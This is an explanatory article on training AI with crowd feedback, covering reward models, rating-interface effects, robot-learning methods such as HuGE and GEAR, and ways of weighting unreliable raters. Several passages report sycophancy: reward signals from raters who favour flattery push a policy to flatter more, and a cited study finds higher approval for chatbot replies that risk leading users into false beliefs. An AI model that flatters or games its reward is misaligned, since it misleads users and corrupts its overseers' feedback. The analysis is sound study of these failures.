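# Training AI systems on feedback from large crowds, and how the rating interface shapes what they learn

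## How ratings from many people become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for the behaviour they want, such as a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. People rate or compare the system's outputs, software turns these judgments into a numerical reward, and training adjusts the system to increase that reward. Crowd feedback, which comes from many people with no special skill in the task, is cheap enough to collect in bulk.

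In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and had them choose between the two video clips in each pair. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each choice took three to five seconds. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did, and five hours or less of their time was enough to teach the system most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

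The method is now one of several stages in training language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside training on written examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and AI models now supply part of the preference data. Human judgments still play a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

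### Who answers, and in what form

Volunteer groups are the smallest crowds. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, used five volunteers, who each received a task description and a short practice round. Volunteers' labels cost almost nothing, but a project can't simply buy more of them.

A buyer who pays raters can pick the items, write the instructions and drop careless raters. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, paid them a fixed hourly wage and had them read a tutorial first. This gets expensive at industrial scale. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches.

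Product users give feedback while they are busy with something else. An extra label costs the developer almost nothing, and users know what they wanted from the answer, which a hired rater has to guess. But the developer does not choose who the users are or what they ask.

What these people can express depends on the form of the feedback. A yes/no judgment is the quickest deliberate answer, but it shows only which side of the rater's own threshold an output falls on. Choosing the better of two outputs, called a pairwise comparison, takes more reading but doesn't require the rater to invent a scale. Christiano and colleagues found it easier for people than scoring in some tasks. It doesn't record how much better the chosen output is, or why. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) makes the same criticism of preference data in general, and adds that comments in ordinary language would include the reasons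 but are hard to use in training. A slider or a seven-point scale records the strength of a judgment, but people must then put a number on things like a poem in Shakespearean style.

Live products usually collect feedback through reaction buttons and logged behaviour. A thumbs-up takes one tap, but most users don't bother. In Cider Chat, a coding assistant, users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Every follow-up message is also a possible clue to whether the last answer helped, which gave the researchers something to analyse on about 83% of user turns. Other clues include an accepted suggestion, a closed tab or a repeated question. These clues require no effort from users, but somebody has to decide what they mean, since a user who asks again may be annoyed or interested.

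*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats all human feedback as measurement, whether it comes from a button, a slider or a sensor. People want to give expressive feedback, but the algorithm needs feedback it can learn from, and pairwise comparison has become the standard compromise.

### One comparison, from click to policy

Suppose a rater reads a question and two answers, then clicks on one answer. The software stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one as a label.

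To learn from it, the developer needs an assumption about how clicks relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers A depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer's chance is 73% if it leads by 1 point, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may even be wrong, as long as the rater found it better than the alternative.

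The scores come from a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training fits that number to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the reward model scores A one point above B, a click on A produces a loss of 0.31 and a click on B produces a loss of 1.31. Surprising clicks move the scores more, because each click pushes the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave the other choice, which is 0.27 for a click on A and 0.73 for a click on B. If a hundred raters judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the pushes cancel when the gap is about one point, so the split in votes determines the gap in scores. The other 27 raters may have been careless, had different taste, or spotted a real flaw in A, but the loss is the same in each case.

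Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the contractor couldn't compare. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted preference for either clip at 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better.

Once the reward model is ready, training no longer needs the raters. The policy, which is the system being trained, produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A limited number of ratings can therefore guide training on a far larger number of answers that no rater saw. This is the method's appeal but also its weakness, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that people compared.

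Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = reward-model score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single sampled answer, software can estimate it as the log of the answer's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the starting model. If the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the difference is 10, and with λ at 0.05 the penalty takes half a point off the answer's reward. Lambert writes that when optimisation goes too far, models produce repeated text, switch languages, or write readable mathematics with badly wrong results. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong answers.

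### Reward, guide or filter

In principle, a person could score every action directly, without a reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this usually impractical because the system needs a score at least once per attempt, and learning stalls while it waits. So human feedback usually provides the reward indirectly, as the target that a reward model learns to predict.

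Feedback can also guide exploration. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), people's comparisons steer where a robot explores, and the robot learns the skill from what happens there. A wrong comparison then sends the robot on a detour without changing what counts as success, which a wrong reward would do.

The remaining use of ratings is as a filter. A developer can sample many answers, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and train on those. Selection helps even without further training. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, using a reward model fitted to pairwise choices made by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Human judges preferred the small model's ordinary answers to those of a stronger reference model 33.9% of the time, and its selected answers 45.1% of the time. A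 developer can also skip training and use people's votes only to decide whether a new version is fit to release.

A release check that uses the same interface as the training data is likely to overstate the model's quality. Bansal and colleagues built one reward model from pairwise choices and another from ratings on a 1–7 scale, then used each to select responses. When human judges made pairwise choices, the first reward model gained 11.2 points over the original model and the second gained 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. The difference under ratings is small, but which reward model appeared better depended on how the judges were asked.

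### The parts of a feedback interface

A feedback interface is everything between a person's judgment and the recorded label: what the person sees, what the question is, which answers are possible, when the question comes, and who chooses to answer. Volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* pressed the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, or the space bar to record a tie. They were supposed to avoid ties, and each clip showed its total score as a tiebreaker. In comparisons of this kind, most labellers still picked the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Each of these details could have been different, and experiments on each part of the interface show that such details matter.

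Kern and colleagues randomly assigned paid raters to different versions of a task for labeling 3,000 tweets. Raters marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, and 58.8% when each question had its own screen, with hate speech first. The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. The one-screen model's predictions about offensive language differed from those of the other models, which largely agreed with one another.

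Ratings also depend on the question itself and what comes before it. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. Their own closest comparison found a much smaller gap, 29.6% against 28.2%, so the size of an order effect in one study does not reliably predict its size in another.

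Bansal and colleagues collected both 1–7 ratings and pairwise choices for the same 500 pairs of answers. The two methods gave different results for about 60% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a preference, but in about 14% of all pairs, the ratings favored one answer and the pairwise choices favored the other.

The timing of ratings can affect what a chatbot learns. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots trained on ratings from simulated shoppers. One learned from immediate ratings, and the other from ratings given after the simulated shoppers had seen how the purchase turned out. Real people then shopped with the help of a chatbot and rated it right after deciding whether to buy. The two chatbots scored about the same, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone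 rated again. This time the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 2.65 and the other scored 3.71.

Ratings also depend on who chooses to give them. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, and 2% of disappointed users click a thumb but only 0.5% of satisfied ones do. The thumbs will split evenly between up and down. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (2026) also assumes that unhappy users respond more often, and proposes reweighting the feedback by how common each topic really is. This corrects the mix of topics, but it removes the bias fully only if, within a topic, the decision to click is unrelated to the quality of the answer, which is doubtful.

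### Random error and shared bias

Some mistakes are random errors that differ from one rater to the next, caused by a slipped finger, a skimmed paragraph or a bad mood. They tend to cancel out when many ratings are combined. If 73% of attentive raters prefer answer A and a tenth of the crowd clicks at random, the expected share for A falls to about 71%. A's lead shrinks a little, but A still ranks first. Taking the majority answer of several raters works for the same reason.

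Shared bias is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, and collecting more ratings makes it worse. If 73% of people prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, a million more clicks only make the reward model favor flattery more reliably, and training then pushes the policy to flatter more. Checks on agreement don't catch this, because raters who share a blind spot also agree with each other. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others on 62.7% of pairwise choices, which indicates a good deal of noise or difference in taste, but a crowd with a shared blind spot could agree far more often.

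Sharma and colleagues found something close to a shared bias in thumbs data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They classified more than 500,000 rated conversations by whether the chatbot risked leading users into false beliefs or taking over their moral judgments and personal decisions. Conversations with that risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false, but was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with open regret. Users marked the chatbot down for harm they had noticed. The evidence is limited because each thumb covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Such a bias also does not always carry straight over into training. On a set of test prompts, a reward model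 that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged replies with these risks.

Kern and colleagues' raters all read the same definitions and judged tweets that the researchers had picked. Collecting feedback from anyone who uses a live product tends to widen what it covers, because users bring questions that no research team would have listed, in situations with real consequences. It also gives the developer less control over accuracy. The developer can't make users read a tutorial or look up a fact before they click, and often can't tell a serious thumbs-down from a joke. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes crowds as having "mixed skills and motives", with reliable trainers in short supply. A developer can regain some control by screening users or giving some more weight than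 others, but correcting a bias that most of them share requires a standard of accuracy from outside the crowd.

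## Robots guided by volunteers' comparisons

Designers who can't remove a crowd's mistakes can still limit the damage those mistakes do. In 2023, researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Washington used this idea to build a robot-learning method called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). Robot projects that recruit crowds now mostly ask them for something other than comparisons, but HuGE is still the clearest design for using feedback that is easy to get and often wrong.

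According to *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, the paper that introduced HuGE, a reward in reinforcement learning both defines success and guides the robot toward it. Success is often easy to define, as when the task is to open a cabinet. But a robot arm rewarded only for opening the cabinet may never do so by moving at random, so engineers write a more detailed reward, watch how the robot responds, and revise the reward. HuGE keeps the simple definition of success and uses people's clicks only to guide the robot.

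Robots can also explore without human guidance, but the researchers showed two ways this goes wrong in a simulation of a nine-room floor. A robot that sought out unfamiliar places found the target room but also searched all the others. Another, which relied on what it had learned from its own attempts, headed for the target and ran into a wall.

### From a click to a new attempt

The HuGE web page shows a rater two states that the robot has reached, each a snapshot of the robot and the objects around it. The rater clicks left, right or "I don't know" to indicate which state is closer to the goal. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the software skips the batch and continues training.

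The answers train a goal selector, a neural network that estimates how far any state is from the goal. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model with distances in place of scores, so a state that raters tend to judge closer gets a smaller distance. The selector can also estimate distances for states nobody has compared, so the robot still has some guidance when the raters are away.

Before each attempt, the software picks one of the states the robot has already reached, which the researchers call a breadcrumb. States with a smaller estimated distance have a better chance:

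P(picking state s) = e^(−α·d_s) / (sum of e^(−α·d) over all states reached so far)

The number α sets how much the software relies on the selector. With α at 1, three states at distances 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. With α at 0, they all have the same chance, so the clicks have no effect.

The robot then uses its current policy to travel to the breadcrumb. Once it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it takes random actions for a while. Some of these lead to states a little closer to the goal, which can serve as breadcrumbs later.

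The policy itself learns without any clicks. It takes two inputs, the robot's current state and the state it should reach, and outputs an action. After an attempt, the software treats each state the robot reached as if it had been the goal all along, a technique called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the robot set out for the cabinet and opened the microwave by accident. The recording is then a correct example of how to open the microwave. Training raises the probability of the recorded actions, given the relabelled goal:

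maximise the sum of log π(action taken | current state, state reached later)

The robot trains its policy with ordinary supervised learning, using its own recordings as the correct answers. As the policy improves, the robot reaches distant breadcrumbs more reliably and explores from farther out.

### One wrong click, used in two ways

Suppose the goal is to open a cabinet. State A shows the cabinet half open, and state B shows an open microwave and a closed cabinet. A volunteer misreads the task and clicks B.

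In HuGE, the click slightly lowers B's estimated distance and raises A's. Other people's correct clicks on similar pairs move the estimates back. But if enough volunteers make the same mistake, the estimates could swap, leaving B at distance 1 and A at distance 2. With α at 1 and only these two states to choose from, the robot would then set out for the half-open cabinet in 27% of attempts instead of 73%. The other attempts would end at the microwave. The policy would learn nothing false about the cabinet from them, because they are accurate recordings of how to open a microwave, but they would not help it open the cabinet. The robot would need about 2.7 times as many attempts to get the same practice at the cabinet.

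Suppose the developer uses the same clicks as a reward, as Christiano and colleagues did. The reward model scores the open microwave higher than the half-open cabinet, so reinforcement learning makes the actions that open the microwave more likely. Once the robot reliably opens the microwave, any small change in behaviour lowers its reward, and training suppresses the change. The robot then practises less at the cabinet, so raters see fewer pictures that would let them correct the mistake. Marcel Torne, who led the work on HuGE, said in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that in such designs "the agent would take the reward function too seriously".

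How well HuGE protects against wrong clicks depends on α. If the estimates swap and α is 5, the robot sets out for the cabinet in fewer than 1% of attempts, which in practice is almost as bad as being trapped. A low α gives more protection, but it also wastes correct clicks because the robot goes back to exploring in all directions.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* makes the stronger claim that the policy still converges to the optimal solution when feedback is wrong or absent. Later theory supports this only under certain conditions. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies the family of relabelling methods to which HuGE's learner belongs. It proves that these methods reach optimal behaviour when each action always has the same result, and shows that behaviour stays near-optimal when chance plays only a very small part.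 Otherwise the methods can be unstable, because relabelling ignores luck. If a thrown sock once bounces into the right corner by accident, relabelling treats the throw as a correct way to get it there. The proofs also cover only finite environments and do not account for neural network errors.

Relabelling also discards some information. When a robot aims for the cabinet and ends up at the microwave, the recording also shows that its actions were wrong for the cabinet. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this as the central limitation of such learners, which treat every attempt as a success at something and never as a failure.

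### Simulated tasks and simulated mistakes

The researchers first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, using a formula instead of human raters to provide the labels. Two tasks involved navigating rooms or a maze. In the others, a robot arm pushed a puck around walls, opened three parts of a kitchen in order, stacked three blocks, or built a small castle from four pieces. The table gives the distance left to the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

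| Task | HuGE | Comparisons used as the reward | Relabelling without guidance | Hand-written detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 | 12.75 |

HuGE did far better than the method that used comparisons as the reward, but wrong answers may not explain the gap, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms. The reward-based method used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO did just as badly at stacking when its reward was the hand-written formula, so raters' mistakes can't explain that failure. The researchers had not tuned the formula for PPO, and a better one might have closed some of the gap.

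In a separate experiment in the four simulated rooms, the researchers tested the effect of labelling mistakes by adding random noise to the distances used to generate the labels. The start was about 1.6 units from the goal, and neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 units apart. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each distance separately, the labels put two states one room apart in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With this much noise, the goal selector favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. The robot explored around all three and learned to reach each of them. Learning took longer than without noise, but the final policy was just as accurate.

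This is good evidence about random error but much weaker evidence about shared bias. Volunteers could easily share a bias here, because a spot just across a wall from the goal looks close in a picture. The formula that produced the labels took the walls into account, so the experiment never included this mistake.

Slow and scarce feedback had a similar effect to noise. The researchers varied the gap between rounds of questions from 1 attempt to 500. With longer gaps, the robot needed fewer labels in total but took longer to learn. Five labels per round worked about as well as 100, but one was too few. When the researchers stopped updating the selector before the robot had found the last room, the robot still reached it, but more slowly. They suggest asking more often when training a real robot, because its time usually costs more than the raters'.

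Learning a selector also reduced the number of labels needed. An earlier method, Dynamical Distance Learning, sends the robot to the exact state a person picked and doesn't generalise from the choice. HuGE needed 40% fewer labels than a version without a learned selector with questions every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer with questions every 500. At the 500-attempt interval, three of the four runs without a selector failed.

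### The crowd and the robot arm

For the main experiment with people, the researchers recruited 109 unpaid volunteers from among their acquaintances. The volunteers lived in 13 countries, although 72% were in the United States or Spain. Almost half were under 25, and about two in five had a graduate or professional degree. They watched a video of a simulated arm opening a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, saw a few worked examples, and then compared pictures on a phone or computer. A full set of 30 questions took less than two minutes.

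The crowd's 2,678 labels trained the simulated kitchen robot better than the formula's labels did. The researchers suggest that people took in more of the picture than the simple formula measured. The crowd's labels also worked better than 1,670 labels from four annotators, so using more than a hundred people with little training didn't spoil the result. But the crowd gave 60% more labels, so the comparison doesn't show that a varied crowd is better than a small one.

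The appendix to *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* describes a single annotator for each of the two tasks on real robot arms, although MIT News reported that this crowd had trained those arms too. In one task, an arm learned to pick up socks and put them in the right places, with about 130 labels. The main text gives the training time as 20 hours and the appendix as about 30, so the annotator answered a question every 9 to 14 minutes on average. In the other task, the arm learned to draw the letter U on an erasable board in about 6 hours, with 150 labels.

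Both arms started with five imperfect demonstrations by a person. These trained the policy. They also trained the goal selector, because the software treated later moments in a demonstration as closer to the goal than earlier ones. A drawing attempt had 12 steps, so one full demonstration gives 78 comparisons and five give 390, more than twice the number of clicks from the annotator. This makes it hard to tell how much the clicks contributed. In simulation, at least, demonstrations alone were often not enough. Copying five of them left the kitchen robot 11.38 units from its goal, and adding HuGE reduced the distance to 0.87.

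### Learning without resets

With HuGE, everything goes back to its starting position before each attempt. This takes no effort in a simulation, but with a real robot someone has to do it by hand or automate it. In the sock experiment, a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners, and in the drawing experiment, a script moved the board's eraser.

Members of the same team set out to remove this step in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne et al., 2023), which introduced GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning). A GEAR robot alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to the start. One policy is enough for both directions because it accepts any state as its target.

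HuGE's way of choosing breadcrumbs depends on resets. It can pick any state the robot has reached before, because every attempt starts from the same place as the one that reached it. A GEAR robot isn't reset, so it may be anywhere when it needs its next target. Suppose a puck is stuck in the corner of a table, and the most promising breadcrumb shows it beside the goal. If the arm has only pushed the puck to that spot from the middle of the table, it has no practice at getting it out of the corner. It may push at the puck for the rest of the attempt and record nothing useful. The volunteers can't prevent this, because they judge how close a state is to the goal, not whether the robot can reach that state from where it is.

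GEAR therefore filters the candidates first. A second model estimates how often, in past attempts, the robot went from its current state to each candidate. GEAR discards candidates below a threshold and then, like HuGE, picks from the rest by estimated distance. If none are left, the robot moves at random. GEAR also picks a new target every five steps, while HuGE picks one per attempt. In a simulated pushing task without resets, GEAR's robot reached far more of its targets than HuGE's, even though it had less time for each.

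GEAR did better than HuGE and several other methods on four simulated tasks without resets, again with labels from a formula. But the filter needs careful tuning. In the four-room task, a threshold of 5 worked better than 1, 10 or 20.

Balsells and colleagues then trained two real robots on labels from paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A wheeled TurtleBot learned to cross a room full of obstacles in 8 hours, with 453 labels from 40 people. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl across a table in one hour, with 200 labels from 22 people. Raters got $0.50 for each set of 12 questions, so the TurtleBot's labels would have cost less than $30 before fees.

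The robots had help beyond the volunteers' comparisons. Each started with about 10 recordings of a person steering it. A camera above the TurtleBot tracked its position through coloured markers and helped it avoid collisions. About once every half hour, someone had to nudge the bowl free when it got stuck in a corner. This was much less work than a reset after every attempt, but it meant the robot did not learn entirely by itself.

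The raters' expertise made little difference. In the simulated rooms, 78 people from Mechanical Turk each answered the real questions plus four control questions with known answers. The researchers discarded the answers of 12 people who did badly or left questions blank. This is a much cruder check than estimating each rater's reliability. The robot learned about as well from the remaining 66 people as from 29 recruited through a university mailing list, most of them experts in computer science or robotics. But expertise helps little in judging which of two spots is closer to a target.

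### What these comparisons can't teach

HuGE and GEAR both need a goal that a single snapshot can show, such as an open cabinet or a finished letter U. A backflip doesn't qualify, because the robot ends up standing much as it began. Relabelling also needs such a goal, because it can turn an attempt into a training example only if the robot ended in a state that a person could have asked for.

The drawing task was close to this limit. A stray line stays on the board for the rest of the attempt, so few recordings showed anything close to a correct U. The researchers had to expand the robot's exploration a few steps at a time. They also had no formula for judging the drawings, so two people scored them from 0 to 10.

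Raters must also be able to recognize progress. In the kitchen, the sliding cabinet had to come first, then the microwave, then the hinged cabinet, and the volunteers knew this only from the instructions. Many useful steps, such as taking a shelf out to reach a screw behind it, look like steps backwards to someone who doesn't know the task. A crowd of laypeople would tend to misjudge such a step in the same way. HuGE would then explore the wrong places, and with a high α it might hardly ever try the right one.

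The method also doesn't account for how the robot reaches its goal. An arm that sets a glass down gently and one that slams it down can produce the same final snapshot. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments watched video clips, so they could reward graceful movement. Showing clips to HuGE's volunteers wouldn't be enough, because their answers affect only where the robot explores, which keeps both their mistakes and their preferences out of the policy.

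This may be a good tradeoff for a robot that has to open a cabinet, but it's a poor one when the system is supposed to learn people's preferences. Chatbot developers have no snapshot of a good answer to aim for, so they have to use people's judgments as the reward or, more cautiously, as a filter.

Both methods have a similar problem with safety because they rely on random movement. Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration first among their method's limitations. A volunteer who sees a robot heading for the stairs can respond only by marking the other picture as closer to the goal.

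### What robot crowds do now

Some recent work still uses comparisons as a reward but tries to reduce how many are needed. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* gave 400 comparisons of clips in which a simulated robot opened a window. A standard preference-based method performed poorly with so few labels, but the robot learned faster and succeeded more often when the researchers combined the comparisons with a rough hand-written reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes asking people only about actions the system is uncertain about, and tests this with simulated feedback.

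Most robot projects now ask crowds for demonstrations. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes crowdsourcing methods that let many people record examples of a task, for instance by steering a distant robot with a phone. *COBALT* (2026) collected more than 7,500 demonstrations with a phone-based system of this kind. In *Robot Learning with Super-Linear Scaling* (2024), people supplied phone scans of real rooms, and the robots trained in simulated copies, where the scene is easy to reset. The researchers chose simulation partly because learning without resets in the real world still needed occasional human help and a lot of practice.

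Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent contrast with HuGE in *CrowdMAPS*. They asked 47 people to look at moments from real robot recordings and suggest other good moves the robot could have made. Most participants had never used a robot arm. They answered by posing a 3D model of the robot in a web browser, typically in 7 to 12 seconds. Robots trained on ten moves per moment had an average success rate of 74.2%, compared with 38.7% for robots trained on one.

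These answers contain much more information than a click on one of two pictures, but the policy is trained on them directly, so a bad answer teaches the robot a bad move. A researcher therefore checked every submission by hand and accepted 51% to 98% of them, depending on the task.

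## Deciding which raters to trust

The CrowdMAPS researcher could check every answer by hand before a robot learned from it, but nobody can do that with 90,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a public chatbot. Developers instead try to work out from the labels themselves which ones to trust. Their budgets are also limited, and one reliable rater may cost as much as a dozen unreliable ones.

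### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. For an odd number of raters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance that most of them are right is:

P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such raters, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one expert with 90% accuracy. At the roughly four cents per comparison that Balsells and colleagues paid, nine votes cost about 38 cents, which is probably less than the expert charges. The number of votes needed rises quickly as raters become less accurate. If each is right only 60%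 of the time, matching the expert takes about 40 votes.

Now suppose the raters share a weakness for flattery, and when one answer flatters them, each is right only 40% of the time. The majority vote is then right 35% of the time with three raters, 27% with nine, and about 2% with 99. Voting amplifies the typical rater's tendency, so when each rater is right less than half the time, adding more raters makes the result worse.

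A plain vote also wastes information when raters differ in skill. Suppose four raters are right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Their majority, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right 74% of the time. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's chance of being right. This gives weights of 2.2, 1.4, 0.4 and −0.8. The last weight is negative because the fourth rater is wrong 70% of the time, so their vote is evidence for the opposite answer. The weighted vote is right 91% of the time. Most of the gain over a plain vote comes from identifying the best rater, since following that rater alone would give 90%.

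### Estimating reliability without known answers

Balsells and colleagues caught careless raters by using control questions with known answers. But most pairs of chatbot answers have no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that doesn't need one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the move from majority votes to models of this kind a milestone.

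The software first guesses the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote, and scores each rater against those guesses. It then guesses the labels again, giving more weight to the raters who scored well, and rescores everyone. It repeats this until the scores settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each judge the same ten pairs. They all agree on two pairs. On the other eight, Ana is outvoted once, Ben twice and Carl five times. Measured against the majority, Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 50%. At 50%, Carl's votes carry no weight, so when Ben and Carl outvote Ana, the odds are 9 to 4 in her favour, and the software reverses the majority's verdict with 69% confidence. When it rescores the raters using its probabilities for all ten pairs, Ana gets 89%, Ben 77% and Carl 38%. Because Carl is now below 50%, his votes count slightly against whatever he chooses from then on.

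With only ten pairs, the loop can easily rank the wrong person as the most reliable. It also finds only a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting guess. With more data it does well. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that a version of the method has an exponentially small error rate and estimates the raters' abilities accurately.

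Instead of one score, the original method gives each rater a table showing the chance of each possible answer for each possible truth. This separates a rater who makes random mistakes from one who overuses the "tie" button. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the loop on ratings of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people looked in clips of their faces.

The method assumes that, once the true label is fixed, raters err independently. According to the 2013 analysis, it is sensitive to wrong assumptions, while majority voting is robust to them. The independence assumption most obviously fails when raters share a bias. If most raters fall for flattery and miss a factual error, the first guess at the label is wrong, so those raters get the best scores and the one person who noticed the error gets marked down. The loop cannot detect this from the votes.

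### Agents with unreliable trainers

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to agents that learn games. Its trainers mark single actions as right or wrong. It starts from Advise, a 2013 algorithm for one trainer whose reliability C is known in advance:

trainer's weight for an action ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ

Δ is the number of times the trainer called the action right, minus the number of times they called it wrong. If C is 0.8, each "right" multiplies the action's weight by 4. If C is 0.5, feedback has no effect. If C is 0.3, each "right" multiplies the weight by 0.43, so praise makes the action less likely. The agent multiplies these weights by the probabilities in the policy it learned from the game's own reward.

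The new algorithm estimates C separately for each trainer. It alternates between working out the best action in each situation and counting how often each trainer agreed with that action. In the experiments, every trainer started with the equivalent of 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so ten answers weren't enough to rate anyone as infallible or useless. With these starting counts, the algorithm was also slow to detect bad trainers. Someone who is right 30% of the time has to give about 200 answers before the two counts are equal and their feedback is no longer trusted.

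This agent learns from its own experience as well as from its trainers, whereas raters are the only source of truth for chatbot answers. If the trainers all praise a losing move, the agent's experience counts against their praise. In principle this gives some protection from shared bias, but the researchers didn't test it. Their trainers were copies of an already trained agent, set to give wrong answers at fixed rates.

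The researchers tested reliability estimation separately in a tiny Pacman game with two pellets and one ghost. One agent always assumed that feedback was right 80% of the time, whether the true rate was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. It learned poorly whenever the assumption was wrong. An agent that estimated the rate learned well at all four levels. The best result came from the agent that assumed 80% when the true rate was 80%, so an agent does somewhat worse if it has to estimate a rate that is already known.

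The other half of the algorithm selects which actions to show the trainers. After each episode, it scores actions by how uncertain it is whether they are the best choice, and the trainers see only those with the highest scores. With four possible actions, one with a 25% chance of being the best gets the maximum score of 1, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.22.

In Pacman, four trainers gave feedback that was right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Feedback on randomly chosen actions raised the area under the learning curve from 547 to 632, and feedback on uncertain actions raised it to 661. Asking about uncertain actions instead of random ones made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. It helped most on a frozen lake where the agent had to pass through narrow gaps between holes. On the hardest map, the score was 26.4 with feedback on uncertain actions, 19.1 with feedback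 on random ones and zero without feedback.

The most practical test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose insulin doses. A virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with random questions and 89% with chosen ones. For a virtual child, the figures were 37%, 50% and 54%. Most of the improvement came from having any feedback at all. These experiments didn't include a comparison with an agent that gives all its trainers equal weight, so they don't show how much estimating reliability helps in a mixed crowd.

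Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, did make that comparison, again with simulated raters. The agents' only reward came from raters' choices between clips of behaviour, so the method had to judge raters only by how they agreed with one another. Two raters who err independently agree on 74% of pairs if they are right 90% and 80% of the time, but on 58% if they are right 90% and 60% of the time. A rater who agrees unusually often with everyone else is therefore probably reliable. The software puts the patterns of agreement in a matrix and takes the raters' weights from its leading eigenvector, which requires a few lines of code and no tuning.

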